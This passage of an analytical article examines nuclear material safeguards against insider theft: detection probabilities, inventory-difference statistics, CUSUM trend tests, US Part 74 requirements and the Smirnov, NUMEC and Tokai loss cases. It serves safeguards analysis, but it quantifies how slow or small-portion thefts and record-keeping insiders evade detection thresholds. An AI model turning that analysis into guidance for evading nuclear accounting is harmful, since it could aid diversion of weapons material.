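The part in square brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the expression can never exceed 1 − q. If q is 0.2, the safeguard will detect at most 80 percent of such thefts, whether the insider takes 20 portions or 20,000. Sicherman's Weibull curve, by contrast, always approaches certainty if P₁ and P₂ are above zero. The curve is therefore better suited to a check that gets worse with repetition than to one that may never work.

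In the exercise with 20 portions, a blind spot does more damage if several safeguards share it. Suppose q is 0.2:

| Safeguards that share the blind spot | Pd |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Exit checks | 0.93 |
| Exit checks and acquisition checks | 0.84 |
| Exit checks, acquisition checks and the inventory | 0.78 |

If only the exit checks are blind, the other safeguards make up for most of the loss. If all the safeguards are blind to the same person for the same reason, the chance of missing the theft rises from 3 percent to 22 percent, and almost all of that comes from the blind spot. Adding safeguards with the same blind spot would hardly help, but even a mediocre one would help a lot if it didn't share that weakness. For example, a second inventory with a 0.3 chance of detection, carried out by people this insider cannot influence, would raise Pd from 0.78 to 0.84.

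### The insider who keeps the records

The most obvious theft a check can miss is one by the person who runs it. Oak Ridge warns that an inventory's chance of detecting a theft "may be small or zero" if the insider conducts the inventories or maintains the records. In Sicherman's example, only one custodian carries out the daily check. The chance that it detects a theft by that custodian is effectively zero, even over a year of daily checks.

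The original exercise assumes that the facility is as likely to detect a small removal as a large one. Under that assumption, setting the inventory's chance of detection to zero lowers Pd from 0.68 to 0.54 for 5 portions, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for 20. If the hazard instead falls with the square of the amount, the same change lowers Pd for 20 portions from 0.42 to 0.18. An insider who controls the records is therefore most dangerous when portions are too small for the other safeguards to detect, because the facility then depends most on its records.

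The developers of ASSESS took this into account. In *A database model for evaluating material accountability safeguards effectiveness against protracted theft* (1993), Sicherman wrote that an evaluation can credit accounting checks only if it considers how an insider might subvert them. The database records each accounting activity, the access and authority that different insiders have over it, and detection probabilities. It made evaluations more consistent, but Sicherman acknowledged that where tampering is possible, the probability estimates may depend on the subjective judgment of experts at the facility. He recommended testing the estimates in exercises.

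Sicherman's model can also compare improvements, including more frequent inventories, additional independent inventories, rotation of the staff who take them and a computerised accounting system. More frequent inventories do little to detect theft by a record keeper who still controls the results. Independent inventories and rotation are more useful because they change who does the checking.

### In time for the goal quantity

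The chance of detecting a theft at some point is a poor guide to how much the thief will have taken by then. Sicherman noted in 1987 that a curve of detection over time shows how much sooner one system discovers a loss than another, but not the value of discovering it sooner. For a protracted theft, that value depends partly on how much material is still on the site.

In the exercise with a fixed 0.145 chance of detecting each act, one act per working day and no inventory, staff who detect an act and stop the thief immediately save that portion and all later ones. If staff need five working days to investigate and identify the thief, who keeps stealing in the meantime, they can prevent the full theft only by detecting one of the first 5 acts out of 10, or one of the first 15 out of 20.

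| Portions | Theft detected at some point | Average loss with an immediate response | Goal of 5 kg prevented with a five-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 g | 0.54 | 3.2 kg | 0 |
| 10 of 500 g | 0.79 | 2.3 kg | 0.54 |
| 20 of 250 g | 0.96 | 1.4 kg | 0.90 |

A response that takes five days is useless against the fastest of these thefts. Against the slowest, it is nearly as good as an immediate response at preventing the full theft, although several more portions leave the site in the meantime. Durán therefore recommends making theft take longer, as well as making checks more reliable and less dependent on each other.

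The result depends heavily on the goal quantity. If the thief needs only 2 kilograms, they reach it with the eighth 250-gram portion. Staff who take five days to respond would have to detect one of the first three acts, and the chance of that is 0.37 instead of 0.90. Staff who assume too high a goal will therefore overestimate how much time they have.

An alternative is to judge a system by how much it allows a thief to take. *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses*, a statistical paper from 1988, looks for a test that keeps the largest expected loss as small as possible. This approach rewards early detection, whereas the combined formula counts early and late detection equally.

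The timing of an inventory matters for the same reason. If the insider steals 20 portions and the inventory has a 0.3 chance of detecting the loss, the formula gives the same Pd whether staff do the inventory after the tenth portion or the twentieth. But a prompt response after the tenth could keep the remaining 2.5 kilograms on the site, while after the twentieth all 5 kilograms are gone and the facility can only try to recover them.

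## What inventory checks can and cannot see

In the examples so far, an inventory had a 0.3 chance of revealing a loss. That chance depends on how much is missing, how accurately staff can measure what remains, and how many false alarms the facility will tolerate. Measurement error matters much more for powders and solutions than for items that staff can count.

### Counting items

Checking an item means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether container 417 is in its place with its seal intact. If it is, staff can rely on the original measurement of its contents; if not, they have a definite discrepancy to investigate.

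Staff can detect a large loss without checking every container. If k containers are missing and staff check a random fraction f of the listed containers, the chance that they overlook all the missing ones is about (1 − f)ᵏ.

The NRC's accounting rules are in Part 74 of its regulations, published online in the eCFR. For the most sensitive material, eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987) requires a sampling plan with at least a 99 percent chance of detecting item losses that total 5 formula kilograms. Each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts as 2.5 grams in this unit, so 5 formula kilograms means 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium, which are also the Category I thresholds.

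If each container holds half a formula kilogram, a loss of 5 formula kilograms means ten containers are missing, and staff have to check about 37 percent of the list to detect it. If each holds a tenth of a formula kilogram, the same loss means fifty missing containers, and a 9 percent sample is enough. Theft of many small items is therefore easier to detect by sampling than theft of a few large ones.

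The regulation also requires that staff be able to detect a loss within 30 days for items in a vault, and within three working days for most items elsewhere in the area where people handle the material. For a less sensitive class called Category IB, these limits become 60 days and seven days. Material can fall into this class because it is too big or heavy to hide, or because each container holds so little that a thief would need "protracted diversions" to collect 5 formula kilograms. The limit per container is 0.05 formula kilograms, or 20 grams of plutonium. A thief would have to take more than a hundred such containers, so a slower check may still come in time. But the rule also gives staff longer to notice a theft carried out in small portions.

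### The inventory difference and its error

Staff cannot count a powder that is moving through a process. They measure what was there at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what is there at the end, and calculate:

Inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a process area opens the month with 100 kilograms, receives 60 and sends out 58. According to the books, 102 kilograms should remain. Staff measure 99, so the inventory difference is 3 kilograms. A positive difference means material seems to be missing, and a negative one means staff found more than expected.

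The 3 kilograms could have been stolen, but they could also reflect an error in weighing or sampling, a mistake in the records, or material stuck inside the pipes, which engineers call holdup. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns in its training module that holdup can shift the average inventory difference away from zero even without theft, and that new equipment or a change in the environment can alter how much the difference varies.

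To judge a difference, staff need its standard error, which describes how much it would typically vary through measurement error alone. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, their squares add up. Let the standard error be 1.2 kilograms for each of the two stocks, 0.8 for the additions and 0.7 for the removals:

√(1.2² + 1.2² + 0.8² + 0.7²) = 2.0 kilograms

The 3 missing kilograms are therefore 1.5 standard errors, which happens by chance about once in every fifteen balances.

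### How large a loss has to be

Staff need a threshold above which they treat a difference as an alarm. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and no material is missing, the difference will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5 percent of the time. A facility that accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm therefore sets its threshold there. With a standard error of 2 kilograms, the threshold is 3.3 kilograms, so the difference of 3 kilograms raises no alarm.

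A theft moves the whole distribution upwards by the amount stolen. If the theft equals the threshold, the measured difference is as likely to fall below it as above it, so the chance of detection is only 50 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the loss has to lie another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

Detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error

With a standard error of 2 kilograms and a 5 percent false alarm rate, a loss must be about 6.6 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of detection. More generally, at that false alarm rate, the chance of detecting a loss M is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where σ is the standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

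| Loss, with a standard error of 2 kg | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 1 kg | 0.13 |
| 2 kg | 0.26 |
| 3.3 kg | 0.50 |
| 5 kg | 0.80 |
| 6.6 kg | 0.95 |
| 8 kg | 0.99 |

This facility would probably detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity, but it would miss the loss of 2 kilograms three times out of four. By the same formula, the 0.3 chance of detection assumed earlier for a theft of 5 kilograms implies a standard error of about 4.5 kilograms.

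A lower threshold would catch more thefts but cause more false alarms. Only better measurement can improve detection and reduce false alarms at once, and it gets harder as plants get bigger because errors tend to grow with the amount measured. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a plant that separates 10 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. The standard error for a single week of operation is 4 kilograms, so a loss must reach 13.2 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

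Accounting has one advantage over exit checks, which is that the inventory difference depends on the total missing, whatever the size of each portion. Once a thief has removed 134 portions of 15 grams, the closing stock is about 2 kilograms short, just as if the thief had taken everything in one evening. Slow theft is hard to detect by accounting because it can extend over several balance periods, with only part of the loss in each.

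### What the US rules require

Part 74 reflects this weakness. For facilities licensed to hold 5 formula kilograms or more, it sets much stricter requirements for detecting sudden losses than for detecting gradual ones. These rules exempt reactors and plants that reprocess used fuel. In June 2026 the NRC proposed an explicit licensing route for reprocessing plants as part of an overhaul of Parts 30, 37, 40, 70 and 72, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026).

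The rules divide a plant into unit processes, which are stages with measured inputs and outputs. At each stage, a statistical test must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 5 formula kilograms. The deadline for detection is three working days for the most sensitive material and seven calendar days for Category IB. Staff must also investigate any difference at a stage that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations.

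eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985) defines an "abrupt loss" as one that occurs between one run of the test and the next, however many acts it involves. Three removals on three successive days are one abrupt loss if the test runs every three days. Under the IAEA's definitions, they could be part of a protracted theft.

The regulation sets the required chance of detection, and the alarm threshold follows from it. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 5 formula kilograms, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below 5 kilograms. Less accurate measurements lower the threshold, which gives staff more false alarms to investigate. The last column below assumes 83 tests a year, or about one every three working days.

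| Standard deviation of the test, in formula kg | Alarm threshold | False alarms per test | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.20 | 16 |

A plant in the bottom row would formally comply, but its staff might stop taking alarms seriously. The consequences of an alarm also give managers a reason to measure well. If the test estimates an abrupt loss above 5 formula kilograms, the plant normally has to suspend the affected processing and notify the NRC within 24 hours that it is investigating.

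Tests like these have almost no chance of detecting a thief who takes 15 grams of plutonium every working day. Over three days, the thief takes 45 grams, or 0.11 formula kilograms. In a plant whose test has a standard deviation of 1 formula kilogram, this raises the chance of an alarm from 0.0004 to 0.0006.

For losses of this kind, the regulation requires "a trend analysis" of the sequence of test results at each stage, to see whether they form a significant pattern. It sets no detection probability, amount or deadline for that analysis. The only other check on the total is the physical inventory, at least every six months. Staff have 45 days from the start of the inventory to calculate the inventory difference and its standard error. They must investigate if the difference exceeds three standard errors and also exceeds 200 grams of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 grams of uranium-235 in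 highly enriched uranium. They then compare it with the plant's past differences and report it if it still looks abnormal.

The standard error has to stay below 0.1 percent of the active inventory, which is roughly the sum of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock. This limit is strict as a percentage, but because it scales with the inventory, a bigger plant can miss a bigger loss. A thief who takes 15 grams of plutonium each working day removes about 1.95 kilograms in six months.

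| Active inventory of plutonium | Largest standard error allowed | Difference that triggers an investigation | Chance that a 1.95 kg loss triggers one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 0.3 kg | 0.9 kg | over 0.99 |
| 500 kg | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 0.82 |
| 1,000 kg | 1 kg | 3 kg | 0.15 |
| 2,000 kg | 2 kg | 6 kg | 0.02 |

Even in the smallest of these plants, the inventory result may come too late. A thief who started just after the previous inventory would have taken 2 kilograms within days of the next one, probably before staff had finished the calculation.

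The limits are looser for material that is less useful in a weapon. For the middle category, FindLaw's copy of the regulation allows nine months between inventories. For most low-enriched uranium, the interval is twelve months, and twice the standard error can be up to 9 kilograms of uranium-235, or more in a large plant. The 9-kilogram limit corresponds to a detectable loss of about 15 kilograms.

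### Tests on a series of balances

Several balances together might reveal a loss too small for one balance to show. The simplest approach is to compare each balance with the same threshold, but false alarms then accumulate. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent, a facility has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To bring the yearly figure back to 5 percent, it has to raise the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.6 standard errors, which makes each monthly test less likely to detect a loss. Testing each balance separately also ignores patterns across months, so a year of differences just below the threshold never causes an alarm, even though it is suspicious.

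A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. In the version that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, staff subtract a reference value k from each new inventory difference and add the result to the previous period's total. If the new total is below zero, they reset it to zero. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a decision value h.

Subtracting k stops ordinary errors from building up, and the reset prevents a long run of negative differences from hiding a later loss. Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 4, both in standard errors, and six successive differences are 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2. None exceeds 1.645, but the running total goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 3.4 and 4.1, so the alarm sounds in the sixth period.

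A test that continues indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so analysts usually judge it by its average run length, the average number of periods before an alarm, according to Avenhaus and colleagues. The run length should be long when nothing is missing and short when something is. The figures below are approximations for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Reference value k | Decision value h | Periods to a false alarm | Periods to detect a steady loss of 1 standard error per period | Periods to detect a steady loss of ¼ standard error per period |
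|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 340 | 8 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 940 | 10 | 142 |
| 0.125 | 9.45 | 340 | 11 | 55 |

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays every real one. The best k is about half the loss per period that staff most want to detect, so no single setting is best for both small and large losses. The last row suits a small loss, and the first two suit a larger one.

The other trend test that Oak Ridge describes as typical is an exponentially weighted moving average. Each period, staff multiply the latest difference by a weight, such as 0.2, and add 0.8 times the previous average, so older results count for less and less. With a weight of 0.2, the average has a third of the standard deviation of a single difference, so an alarm limit of three of the average's standard deviations equals one standard error of a single balance. A smaller weight makes older results count for more,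 which helps the test detect a steady loss, but one large loss then moves the average very little.

The laboratory also lists other signs that can trigger an alarm: a change in the slope of the running total, several points in a row close to the limit, or a change in how much the process varies. Each extra rule catches some losses that the others miss but also adds false alarms.

### Balances every week, or every day

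These tests detect a loss sooner if staff close the balance more often, and near-real-time accounting lets them do so without emptying the plant. Kikuchi quotes the IAEA's definition, under which the operator keeps records of stocks and movements almost up to date and closes balances much more often than at a yearly inventory. Staff estimate the material they cannot measure inside equipment and attach an uncertainty to each estimate. They calculate each balance from these estimates and the measured transfers, and the alarm usually comes from a test on the series of balances, such as a CUSUM.

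American developers built early versions of the method, called DYMAC and RETIMAC, for domestic security in the 1970s. International inspectors later adopted it, and several Japanese plants that handle plutonium in bulk now use it. Kikuchi wants to bring it back into security work against insiders, with smaller balance areas than those inspectors use. A smaller area contains less material, so the measurement error is smaller, but the plant then needs good measurements at many more internal boundaries.

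Process monitoring supplies much of the data. Operators already record levels, flows, densities and temperatures to run the plant. A model predicts each reading, and staff investigate if a reading differs too much from its prediction. Hamada and Burr (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, study this kind of monitoring as a way to make frequent accounting possible. They note that accounting is the only safeguards system whose benefits analysts routinely quantify.

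Faster detection again brings more false alarms. An instrument that produces an independent reading every hour, with an alarm at three standard deviations above the prediction, would give about twelve false alarms a year, and a plant has many instruments. Noticing that a tank behaved oddly also doesn't establish that 40 grams are missing. Kikuchi thinks process monitoring is promising as an alarm for unusual events but weaker at determining the amount removed.

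Measurement error also limits machine learning. An unsupervised model learns what normal plant data look like and flags departures from them. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, reports that measurement uncertainty limits the losses such a model can detect. Supervised models, which train on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour, often do better, but a plant has few or no real thefts to use as examples. Engineers can simulate thefts, though the model may then be good mainly at recognising the patterns they thought of.

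### How long a small loss takes to show

There is a limit to what adding up balances can achieve. Suppose a thief takes a constant amount per period, equal to d standard errors of one balance, and the errors in different periods are independent. After n periods, the total loss is n × d standard errors. The error in the total grows too, but only with the square root of n, because independent errors partly cancel. The loss therefore stands out from the error by d × √n, and staff reach the earlier level of confidence (95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms) when this equals 3.29:

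n = (3.29 ÷ d)²

| Loss per period, in standard errors | Periods needed | Total lost by then, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| ½ | 43 | 22 |
| ¼ | 173 | 43 |
| ⅒ | 1,082 | 108 |

The 173 periods for a loss of a quarter of a standard error per period amount to more than three years of weekly balances or fourteen years of monthly ones. If the standard error is 2 kilograms, the thief takes half a kilogram per period and has about 87 kilograms after 173 periods. Halving the amount taken per period quadruples the number of periods and doubles the total loss. A thief who wants only 8 kilograms has them after 16 periods, when the chance of detecting the theft from the cumulative total is still 0.26.

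The CUSUM in the earlier table detected the same loss after 55 periods on average, but an average is a weaker standard than 95 percent confidence, and that CUSUM raises more false alarms. Over 173 periods without theft, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

The figure of 173 depends on errors being independent, which they are not in a real plant, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If staff measure January's closing stock 1 kilogram too high, January's inventory difference will be 1 kilogram too low and February's 1 kilogram too high, so the error cancels out over the two months.

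After any number of periods, the only errors that remain are those in the first and last stocks and in all the transfers. In the example with a 2-kilogram standard error, most of the uncertainty comes from the stocks. Twelve independent balances would have a combined standard error of 6.9 kilograms, but the cancellation reduces this to about 4.1. The thief taking half a kilogram per period can now be detected with 95 percent confidence after 52 periods.

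Systematic errors, by contrast, add up without cancelling, because a scale that reads slightly low today will read slightly low tomorrow. Suppose all the transfer measurements share a constant error with a standard deviation of 0.2 kilograms per period. This would hardly change the uncertainty of a single balance. Over 52 periods, though, the standard deviation grows to 10.4 kilograms, and the constant error lowers the chance of detecting the same thief from 0.95 to 0.64. Because this error grows as fast as the theft, the chance of detection never exceeds about 0.80, however many periods staff add up.

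Avenhaus and colleagues calculated the effect for their model plant over 60 balances of five working days each.

| Assumption about errors | Standard error of the 60-period total | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All balances independent | 31 kg | 102 kg |
| Shared stocks cancel, and staff recalibrate after every period | 20.8 kg | 68 kg |
| Shared stocks cancel, but staff never recalibrate | 154 kg | 508 kg |

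About 15 tonnes of plutonium enter the plant during this time, and the input measurements have a systematic error of 1 percent, which alone comes to 150 kilograms. The resulting error is around five times what Part 74's limit of 0.1 percent would permit. Recalibration helps because it replaces one persistent error with many separate ones, which partly cancel. More frequent inventories with the same uncalibrated instruments would not reduce the total error.

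This is why Part 74 requires licensees to calibrate against traceable standards, estimate the bias of each measurement system and correct for it. Licensees must also investigate when the differences between what suppliers say they shipped and what the plant measures on arrival add up over six months to more than 1 formula kilogram or 0.1 percent of receipts, whichever is larger.

Statisticians can handle the correlation between balances by predicting each inventory difference from the earlier ones and testing only the part they could not predict. These residuals are independent if the analyst has described the errors correctly. Burr and Hamada (2014) apply a joint CUSUM test to such residuals. However, a loss that has been constant from the start looks much like a constant measurement error, so a method that predicts the error from earlier differences will also predict the loss.

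### Frequent balances or one long balance

A facility that closes its books every month is not necessarily better protected than one that does so every year. In the earlier example, each monthly balance has a standard error of 2 kilograms and no systematic error, and the thief takes 8 kilograms. Staff can test each month separately, or wait until December and test the total for the year. Both methods have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per year.

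| How the thief takes 8 kg | Chance of detection by twelve monthly tests | Chance of detection by one yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| In equal parts over twelve months | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The monthly tests are better than the yearly test at detecting the abrupt theft, and they reveal it within weeks. They are close to useless against the slow theft, even though they use all the measurements in the yearly test and more.

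*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) gives the proof of a theorem for the general case, which Avenhaus and the statistician John Jaech had published a year earlier. The theorem treats accounting as a game between an inspector and a thief. The inspector may choose any test on the n inventory differences that has a fixed overall chance of a false alarm. The thief must take a fixed total M over the n periods and may divide it among them in any way.

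If the inspector knew how the thief would divide the total, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, would give the best possible test. That test is a weighted sum of the differences, with weights that depend on the thief's plan and on how the errors are related. The thief prefers the division for which the best test is weakest. Avenhaus shows that all the weights are equal for this division, so the best test is the sum of all the differences. The intermediate inventories cancel in that sum, leaving only the opening stock, the closing stock and the transfers.

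A test of the sum is also equally likely to detect the theft of M however the thief divides it. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of detection is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where σ is now the standard error for the whole period. No other test can guarantee a higher chance. A test tailored to one pattern of theft would be better at detecting that pattern but worse at detecting another.

The theorem deals only with the chance of detecting a theft by a fixed date and places no value on detecting it earlier. An inspector who follows it strictly makes no decision until the end of the year, when the thief may already have everything. The theorem also has no equally simple answer for an abrupt theft in an unknown period. Finally, it assumes that the plant's figures are honest, but insiders may falsify them. Part 74 requires checks that can detect falsified data from any single employee, or from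 certain pairs working together.

A facility can get some early warning without giving up much of the guarantee. Avenhaus and colleagues considered two balance periods and a loss that the yearly type of test would detect 95 percent of the time. When they tested the running total after each period instead, the chance of detection fell only to 93.6 percent if the thief divided the loss equally between the periods, and to 92.6 percent if all of it came in the second. Testing the residuals gave 88 percent for the equal division but over 99 percent for the sudden loss.

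The contrast is much sharper over 60 periods with instruments that nobody recalibrates. If the thief takes 50 kilograms in equal amounts over all 60 periods, even the sum has only a 0.09 chance of detecting the loss, and a CUSUM on the residuals has a 0.05 chance, the same as its false alarm rate. If the thief takes the same 50 kilograms in two blocks of six periods, the CUSUM on residuals detects the loss more than 99 percent of the time. The measurement errors in this model are almost constant, so a theft that starts partway through shows up clearly as a change, while one spread evenly over all the periods does not.

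The paper therefore recommends running two tests together, one on the running total and one on the residuals, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. Halving the false alarm allowance for the running-total test only modestly lowers its chance of detecting an evenly spread loss of 500 kilograms, from about 0.95 to 0.90. Using every available test at once would be a mistake because it would produce too many false alarms.

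A loss that is very likely to be detected may still be detected late. In one case the paper simulates, the plant loses 50 kilograms in equal amounts over the first 40 of the 60 periods. The CUSUM on residuals detects this with a probability of 0.998, but mostly because the losses stop. On average the alarm comes around the 50th period, about ten weeks of operation after the last of the plutonium has gone.

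## What past losses of nuclear material show

Real losses offer a partial check on the calculations so far, which used invented plants and assumed probabilities. In one well-documented case, a plant's accounting missed a slow theft altogether. In others, accounting showed large discrepancies that took years to explain or that nobody has explained.

### The Smirnov case

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow, which researched reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium. According to Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a case study from Sandia, he had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing the uranium, accounting for it and handing it out to research teams. When inflation destroyed the value of his salary in 1992, he began taking uranium home. Camp counts 25 to 30 removals over several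 months, while Smirnov continued his normal duties.

Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 television interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* (the first name in the title is a mistake). He got the idea from a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and he stopped after three and a half months because he thought he had about as much as they did. He actually had some 300 grams more. His target had nothing to do with the amount needed for a bomb. He hoped to sell the uranium for 500 dollars, about two years' salary, and buy a refrigerator and a stove.

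Sources put the total at about 1.5 kilograms but disagree on what that weight measures. Smirnov recalled that investigators counted 1,538 grams. Camp gives nearly 1.5 kilograms of uranium dioxide powder. Potter and Sokova (2002) give about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Mytsykov (1995), an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, gives over 1.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, taken 50 to 70 grams at a time. Uranium dioxide is 88 percent uranium by weight, so at 90 percent enrichment, 1,538 grams of the powder would contain only about 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235.

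By any of these figures, Smirnov took a Category III amount each time and a Category II amount in total, which is the pattern the IAEA warns about. At the same pace, he would have reached the 5-kilogram threshold for Category I in 11 to 14 months.

The accounting raised no alarm because the plant treated some loss of uranium in processing as normal. Camp puts the permitted loss at 3 percent of the facility's material and the theft at 1 percent. These figures imply that the plant had about 150 kilograms and could have lost 4.5 kilograms before anyone had to investigate. Smirnov remembered taking about 1 percent a month against an allowance of 3 percent.

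Camp calls the 3 percent limit unusually high. Under the US rules in Part 74, a plant that had 150 kilograms of uranium-235 at the start and end of a period, and processed little in between, would have to investigate a difference of about 0.9 kilograms. But a stricter limit would have helped only if someone other than Smirnov had weighed and recorded the uranium.

Smirnov also worked alone with the uranium, nobody searched bags, and the exits had no radiation detectors. The chances of detection at acquisition, inventory and exit were therefore all close to zero, however many removals he made. With even a 0.05 chance of detecting each removal, independent of the others, exit checks would have had a 0.72 to 0.79 chance of detecting the theft.

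Police found the uranium by accident while pursuing a different suspected theft. On 9 October 1992 (the date is from The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*), Smirnov took most of the uranium to Podolsk station. He planned to leave it in a luggage locker in Moscow and look for a buyer. On the platform he greeted some neighbours, whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from the factory where they worked. The police detained the whole group and searched Smirnov's bag, and he told them what was in it. In Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police instead suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. Mytsykov mentions that Smirnov had also taken three storage containers, which may be the origin of that version.

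Detection came after Smirnov had taken everything he wanted, but before he had found a buyer. A court gave him three years' probation. Smirnov told Frontline that nobody knew what to do with the recovered uranium since it was "not possible to add it to the totals", presumably because the books had never shown it as missing.

### Missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, much of it from highly enriched uranium owned by the US government. In early 1965, staff from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated the industry before the NRC, took an inventory and found a large shortage. A fuller investigation that winter found that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant started up in 1957. The AEC could attribute about 84 kilograms to known causes, such as waste.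 According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the other 93.8 kilograms, nearly four times the IAEA's significant quantity, had no explanation.

Published figures for the loss vary because it kept growing.

| Date | Uranium-235 lost since 1957 |
|---|---|
| Late 1965 | 178 kg, including 93.8 kg unexplained |
| End of 1966 | about 260 kg |
| Within three years of the AEC's finding | 269 kg |
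| After decommissioning | 337 kg |

The totals for 1965 and 1966 include ordinary process losses, so they are not estimates of theft.

The figure for 1966 comes from the General Accounting Office (1967), which audits government programmes for Congress. Its auditors could not determine what had happened to the uranium because NUMEC's records did not connect losses to particular jobs, parts of the plant or periods. The AEC had found fault with the company's controls in surveys since 1960. In one survey, it discovered that NUMEC had taken no physical inventory between March 1961 and May 1962. In another, in 1964, it found more uranium than the company was accountable for under some of its contracts.

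The AEC mostly responded with suggestions. Since 1955 it had assumed that a company would safeguard its uranium if it had to pay for losses, and NUMEC did pay for what was missing. But payment does not establish where uranium went, and a thief or a foreign government might be willing to cover the cost. Mattson reproduces minutes from February 1966 in which AEC staff conceded that their accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion.

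The size of the loss doesn't settle the matter either. By the end of 1966, the loss was 1.2 percent of the 21,750 kilograms the plant had received. If the AEC had allowed losses of 3 percent of receipts, a rule like Luch's, it would not have raised an alarm until the loss passed 650 kilograms. A constant 1 percent error in measuring receipts could by itself have produced a false shortfall of more than 200 kilograms.

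The AEC, the NRC, the FBI, the CIA and others investigated until the early 1980s, and whether anyone stole the uranium remains in dispute. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, argue that it went to Israel for nuclear weapons. The most important evidence is a report that the CIA found highly enriched uranium near the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona, and that it came from the plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, that supplied NUMEC. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, recorded this in his diary in 1978, but the CIA has not released the analysis. In 1980 a former NUMEC employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading canisters onto a truck at the company's plant one night in early 1965.

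The AEC said it had no evidence of theft, though Mattson finds no sign that it or the FBI looked for any when the shortage came to light. According to a document in the NRC's files, the shortage came from process losses that the company had understated on individual contracts since 1957. Zalman Shapiro, NUMEC's president, denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that government investigators had found no meaningful correlation between the traces at Dimona and the uranium at Apollo. Mattson rejects this and calls the evidence for a diversion "strong but not incontrovertible". In 1978 the General Accounting Office concluded that all the investigations had "ended with no definitive answer", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*.

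Better accounting might have narrowed the possibilities. Reliable monthly inventories would have shown a truckload removed in one night as a sudden loss in one month. Uranium leaking into waste for eight years would have appeared as a small loss in most months, but a slow theft would have looked much the same.

### Plutonium stuck in equipment at Tokai

At Tokai in Japan, the operator knew roughly where its missing plutonium was but could not measure it well. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility opened in October 1988 to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxide powders. Staff handled the powder in 17 glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Designers expected about 1.5 kilograms of plutonium to stick inside each box, about 25 kilograms in all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports that an inspection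 in 1990 found about 20 kilograms. By the spring of 1994, the amount was about 70 kilograms.

Inspectors measured this holdup from outside the boxes with an instrument that Japan and the United States had developed for the purpose. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, gives the instrument's official margin of error as 10 percent, although some engineers thought it could be 15. For 70 kilograms of holdup, that is an error of 7 to 10.5 kilograms, close to the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. If the 10 percent was one standard error, inspectors would have had a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 23 kilograms.

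Japanese officials and the IAEA had discussed the problem privately for years before the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made it public in May 1994. The institute called the plutonium "presently unaccounted for", while the Japanese government insisted that it was not missing. Staff knew where the plutonium was but could not show that all of it was there, so both positions were defensible. Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent critic of Japan's nuclear programme, doubted that any had left the plant.

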